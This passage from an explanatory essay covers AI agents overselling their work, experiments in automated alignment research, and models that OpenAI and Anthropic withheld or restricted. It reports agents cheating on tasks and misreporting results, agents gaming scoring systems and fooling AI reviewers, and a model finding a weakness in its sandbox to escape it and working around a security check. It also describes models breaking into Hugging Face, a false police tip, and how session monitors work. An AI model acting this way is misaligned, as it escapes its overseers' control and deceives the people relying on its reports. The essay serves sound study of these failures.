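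He closed further loopholes. He made the agent restart the checklist after fixing a problem, because otherwise it skipped the remaining steps. He avoided mentioning hurry, because the agent could use it as an excuse. A planning agent split the work into smaller tasks and gave anything unfinished to a new agent with an empty context window. Sometimes several agents attempted the same task and a reviewer picked the best result.

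In the worst-affected projects, these measures removed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. The measures also made work slower and more bloated, and Greenblatt had to tailor them to each problem. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent so much time on it.

Part of the difficulty was that the reviewers were also AI models. They often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled them. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. The reviewers' ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, partly because agents that cheated got less done but looked better.

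This makes repeated attempts a risky remedy for misdirected effort. Suppose 10% of attempts involve cheating and the reviewer misses half of those cases. A single attempt then has a 5% chance of containing undetected cheating. With eight attempts, there is a 34% chance that at least one does, and the reviewer may well pick that one because it looks best. Greenblatt saw more cheating when he assigned more agents to a task, although such tasks also tended to be larger.

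### How far one person's experience goes

Greenblatt's evidence consists of one expert user's observations. He gives few rates and ran no controlled comparison. His work also shifted towards tasks that encourage cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't tell how much of the increase came from the new model.

He notes that his use was unusual, since many of his tasks were near the limit of what the models could manage and had results that were hard to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of the problem. Using several agents may also contribute to the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

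Other users have had similar experiences, so the problem was probably not specific to his setup. One commenter on the LessWrong version said that Opus 4.6 broke working code several times a week and then blamed pre-existing failures, almost never checking whether there were any. A reader of Redwood Research's blog described agents in AI Village, a public experiment, that "solved" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed. But people with such stories are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common the problem is.

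### Predictions and later models

Greenblatt expected the easily noticed faults to improve fairly quickly. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main limits on models' usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought the problem would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work.

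The prediction covers tasks that are as difficult for the newer models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A fixed benchmark can't test it, because the same tasks become easier as models improve.

Results from the first eight months are mixed. Opus 4.7 came out within days of the report, and a commenter who tried it found it less likely to do only part of a job. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on them 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

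*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on that model, found the model more honest overall, especially in agentic work. But peralice's tests in late 2026 found that Fable 5.2 still lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

Overselling may therefore have become less common on tasks that developers measure. Testing Greenblatt's prediction would require repeating his projects with tasks made harder to match the newer models, and nobody has published such a repeat.

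### Whether more capable models are more aligned

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a more favourable account of the trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026). The graphs are "fake" because they show his impressions, not measurements. He argued that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. He also saw no significant scheming in current models, which means developers can use some models to monitor others.

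Some of Anthropic's results support him. In the company's tests, Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but less so than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it described the model as significantly more capable than any earlier one and apparently the best aligned it had released.

The next step up in capability did not bring the same improvement in alignment. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on a difficult coding benchmark, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). But in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, was only about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

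These comparisons can't show that capability itself improves alignment, because developers also changed the training between models. Greenblatt adds that companies work to improve the measures they report, so scores may improve more than behaviour on other tasks. AISI also found no clear trend between cheating and capability, which is evidence against a simple relation between capability and alignment.

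Barak and Greenblatt disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Barak doesn't think alignment is improving fast enough for the increasingly serious uses of AI, and he lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. In the discussion of the Redwood Research report, he called the misalignment Greenblatt described a real problem that developers are making progress on. Greenblatt agreed that current models are very unlikely to be scheming.

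In the same discussion, an employee of an AI company who had sometimes called current models "pretty aligned" said the phrase meant that the models did not show more dangerous behaviour, such as persistently seeking power or undermining oversight. The employee now thought overselling was more common and more important than they had believed. All three said current models are not aligned enough to take over alignment research.

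### If nobody can recognise good research

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research needed to align their successors. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe one version of this plan, in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. If it is, the new agents help assess the generation after that. The plan fails if some generation can build a more capable successor but nobody can tell whether that successor is aligned.

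This could happen because progress in capability is usually easier to verify than progress in alignment. Researchers can train a model, benchmark its capabilities and try again, but they can't safely test alignment by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm. They have to use indirect tests and judge how strong that evidence is. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and that agents trained on human approval will make the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

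More intelligence may not help much if it also makes an agent's unsound arguments more persuasive. Suppose an agent produces 100 research arguments, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept all the sound ones and 20% of the others, so 10 of the 28 accepted arguments are sound, or 36%. A more capable agent produces 20 sound arguments out of 100, and reviewers again accept all of them, but they also accept 60% of the others. A reader then has less reason to trust any given result, because only 20 of the 68 accepted arguments are sound, or 29%.

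Even correct studies can produce too much confidence if they share an assumption. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. They run ten studies, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every one. After the same ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.5%, roughly 100 times as high.

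Greenblatt calls a future of this kind "Slopolis". In it, very capable AI models produce poor work that looks good wherever results are hard to check. He contrasts it with "Hackistan", where the main problem is blatant cheating that people can usually detect afterwards, and "Schemeria", where models clearly pursue long-term goals of their own. At the start of 2025 he thought Hackistan might be more likely, but he now expects something closer to Slopolis around the time AI can fully automate AI research.

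Slopolis could result mainly from misalignment or mainly from missing ability. In a LessWrong comment, Wei Dai suggested that missing ability might be the more serious danger because it is harder to see. People can notice a model's lack of effort even on easy tasks. A model that tries but can't solve the hardest alignment problems may produce answers that convince both its users and itself.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some researchers and forecasters have used that assumption to argue that most of the work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers limit this research more than intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutions able to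 carry it out. These barriers would be a problem even if experts could recognise good research.

### Experiments in automated alignment research

One reply is that much alignment research isn't so hard to judge. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares a lot of it to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. Two experiments from 2026 tested what agents can do when researchers choose a problem with a measurable answer.

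Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This mirrors the difficulty people would have in supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

score = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

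If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that oversold much of their work in Greenblatt's projects. In the experiment, it could do useful research when an outside system measured the result. But the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

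Later checks on different data gave more modest results. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another leading method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to draw out enough of the model's ability.

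In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment problems, including deception, reward hacking and flattery. Five agents at a time read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one more hidden from them.

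On all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts.

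Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. The 2.4% rate is far below the rates Greenblatt saw on his hardest tasks, and Chen's agents had much less to gain by overselling, since a separate program scored their work. The figure could still be too low, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed suspected cases, and it may have been open to the kind of persuasion that misled Greenblatt's reviewers.

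In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had worked to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only ten problems, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

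These experiments are evidence against the claim that automated alignment research can't work at all. They are weaker evidence about the research that worries Greenblatt and Bowkis, because people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended work and that their short trials would miss any failures that appear only when an agent works for days, as Greenblatt's did. Wen and colleagues expect the main human task to become designing evaluations, which METR found models still do poorly.

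Training models for less measurable research has made some progress. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an alignment proposal. A stronger model acted as the expert, giving each plan detailed feedback and a score. Training directly on its scores, with up to roughly 100,000 samples, greatly improved the results. But that model also defined what counted as a good plan, so the gains would include any learned ability to raise its scores without improving the plans. A fairer test would be to carry out plans from before and after the training and compare what researchers learned from them.

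## Models held back from release or from the internet

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release after finding that the model overstated what it had done. OpenAI had planned to launch it the following month in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. When a released model has this fault, users can check its work more closely or switch to another model.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

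The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had or hadn't taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

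OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on the other two.

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain either fault, because the less capable predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did better on both. Training can damage a skill, as when InstructGPT got worse at translation, but saying whether it took an action is much easier for a model than the work at which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. Long tasks may be an exception, because even a model that aims to be honest may misreport what it did if the record of the session no longer fits in its context window.

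The decrease in laziness may be connected with the tendency to exceed the task. Suppose that an obstacle blocks 20 of every 100 tasks. An older model gives up on 18 of them and tries workarounds on the other two, one of which breaks a rule. A more persistent model tries workarounds on 12 of the 20, and six break a rule. It finishes five more tasks legitimately but breaks six times as many rules. In both models, half of the workarounds break a rule. A developer that counted only violations per task would wrongly conclude that the newer model's workarounds were more likely to break rules, when the model had only become less likely to give up. Persistence explains the inaccurate reports less well, although a model that exceeds its task more often has more to leave out.

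OpenAI's standard was for a model that huge numbers of people would use, and rare failures matter more at that scale. If an agent does something harmful and unauthorised once in 100,000 tasks, a company that gives it 200 tasks a day would see this about once every 500 days. A service that handles ten million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day.

The decision is good evidence that alignment rather than ability kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but it doesn't show that the model could have done any particular job if it had behaved better. The Journal compared it with OpenAI's earlier models rather than with people who do the work, and a more honest version might still have failed to design a useful evaluation or an acceptable floor plan. The faults would also matter little for some uses. A model can't mislead anyone about whether a mathematical proof is correct if a program checks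 it line by line, and it has fewer ways to exceed its authority on a computer with no outside connection. But OpenAI had to make a single decision about a general release, which would cover all these uses.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI has published much more about an earlier restriction. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

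In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement to the training method. It had been told to post results only to the messaging service Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to submit a pull request on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it.

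The two sets of instructions conflicted, so missing context might explain why the model chose GitHub. It doesn't explain why the model broke out of the sandbox, since the sandbox was a sign that the company didn't want the model to reach outside sites. Other contestants built on the model's work, so the quality of the work wasn't the problem.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check. It was exceeding its authority, but unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, it openly said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

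Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier. In the training contest, they tried less hard to submit their results and never found a weakness in the sandbox. They may have had much the same inclination but lacked the skill to act on it. If so, they behaved well in older tests partly because they were less capable. Chen and colleagues had looked for this kind of problem, which gets worse as capability increases, in Codex.

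OpenAI also found a cause that is a missing ability. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a model that OpenAI trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. A model that has forgotten a restriction can break it while trying to do what the user wants. But forgetting can't explain the second case, because the model wrote that it was getting round the security check.

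OpenAI then added a monitor that follows a whole session, because each action can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter those of other employees, for no good reason. Because the model doesn't always repeat its misconduct in a replay, the test gives only a rough idea of how well the safeguards work.

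OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Restoring access required a model that followed its instructions for longer and a way for users to see what it was doing and stop it, but it didn't require a model that was better at mathematics.

### Restrictions after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this happened during internal tests of the models' hacking ability, for which the company had reduced their safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

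The breach is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the incidents with the long-running model, because the researchers had removed some protections and were asking the models to hack. It had larger consequences for OpenAI's research, however:

- In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.
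- In September it temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, as Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports.
- On the day the Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody foresaw.
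- In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

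Restrictions on training make it harder to tell misdirected effort from missing ability. A model that doesn't practise with outside tools during training will probably be worse at using them, and a pause in training delays whatever the model would have learned. If next year's model can't do a job, the reason may be that OpenAI restricted training after a model it never released misbehaved.

### Claude on real websites

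Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July 2026 to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*; both October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was well behind the leading ones by then, so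 a model doesn't need unusual ability or persistence to cause this kind of trouble.

Missing context may partly explain the false tip. In the simulated vending business, models often wrote that the customers weren't real. A model in an evaluation could likewise assume that a real website was simulated, and see a false tip as a harmless way to complete the exercise. Missing context explains the workarounds less well, because a restriction applies whether or not the website is real.

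The suspension protects outsiders, but it also makes Anthropic's evaluations less like the work that customers give Claude. A model that can reach only copies of websites may recognise more easily that it is being tested, and this can change its behaviour. In one task, Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Anthropic could therefore learn less about how Claude behaves on the real internet. The suspension covered only the company's own evaluations, so it does not imply that Anthropic judged Claude unfit for customers' work online.

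### When the danger is the ability itself

Developers also restrict models because of their dangerous abilities, regardless of how the models behave. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines thresholds for such abilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Following instructions more reliably can make a model more dangerous, because a criminal hacker would get more use from a model that did exactly what every user asked than from one that sometimes did not.

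Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Fable declines a security researcher's legitimate request, its use is limited, but none of the four explanations applies, because the model has the ability and the information and is doing what its developer intended.

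Governments can ask for such limits too. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, because of security concerns.

One way to sort the restrictions is to ask whether better conduct by the model would have removed the need for them:

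| Restriction | Main reason | Would better conduct have removed the need? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its task | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of its long-running model | Unwanted actions | Yes |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face breach and dangerous hacking ability | Only in part |
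| The US government asks for a staggered release of GPT-5.6 | Security concerns | Probably not |
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos 5.2 | Ability in cybersecurity and biology | No |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists two separate causes of the training pause. One was the breach, and the other was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Soon afterwards, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reported that an upcoming OpenAI model needed additional safety measures before launch because of its capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day.

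Hacking ability is unlikely to have been the hidden reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI released the models before and after it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both were very good at hacking. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

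### Motives and missing figures

Commercial circumstances may have made it easier for OpenAI to give up GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers already had new models to try. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it had less to lose by delaying a model that would attract even more use. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that use of Astra had strained OpenAI's capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI also had reason to look careful after a summer of incidents.

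Cancelling the release also had disadvantages for OpenAI. The company lost the chance to announce the model at its annual developer conference the next day, and it had to admit that its newest system misled people. OpenAI's motives affect how much we can infer from the decision about its commitment to its own standard, but they don't explain why the model did worse on the tests, unless OpenAI misdescribed the results.

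The lack of published results is a bigger problem. Kanchwala points out that the Journal didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model had regressed. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean that dishonest reports rose from 1% to 2% of tasks, which would suggest a demanding standard, or from 1% to 20%, which would suggest a badly behaved model.

OpenAI's standard for release may also have risen. A few months before GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated heavily in METR's tests. GPT-6 Astra then drew fewer flags for misbehaviour than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation. So GPT-6.1 Astra could have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than Sol.

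OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The model rarely cheated in Gray Swan's test. If it is the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with further alignment training, the quick recovery suggests that the shelved model already had the ability to behave well, as with other faults that a little training removes. If it came from a separate training run, the recovery is much weaker evidence of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. Gray Swan's test counts crossing a forbidden boundary, which is close to one of the two faults, but a low rate doesn't show that the model describes its work accurately to users. OpenAI could settle whether both faults were fixed by publishing the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations.
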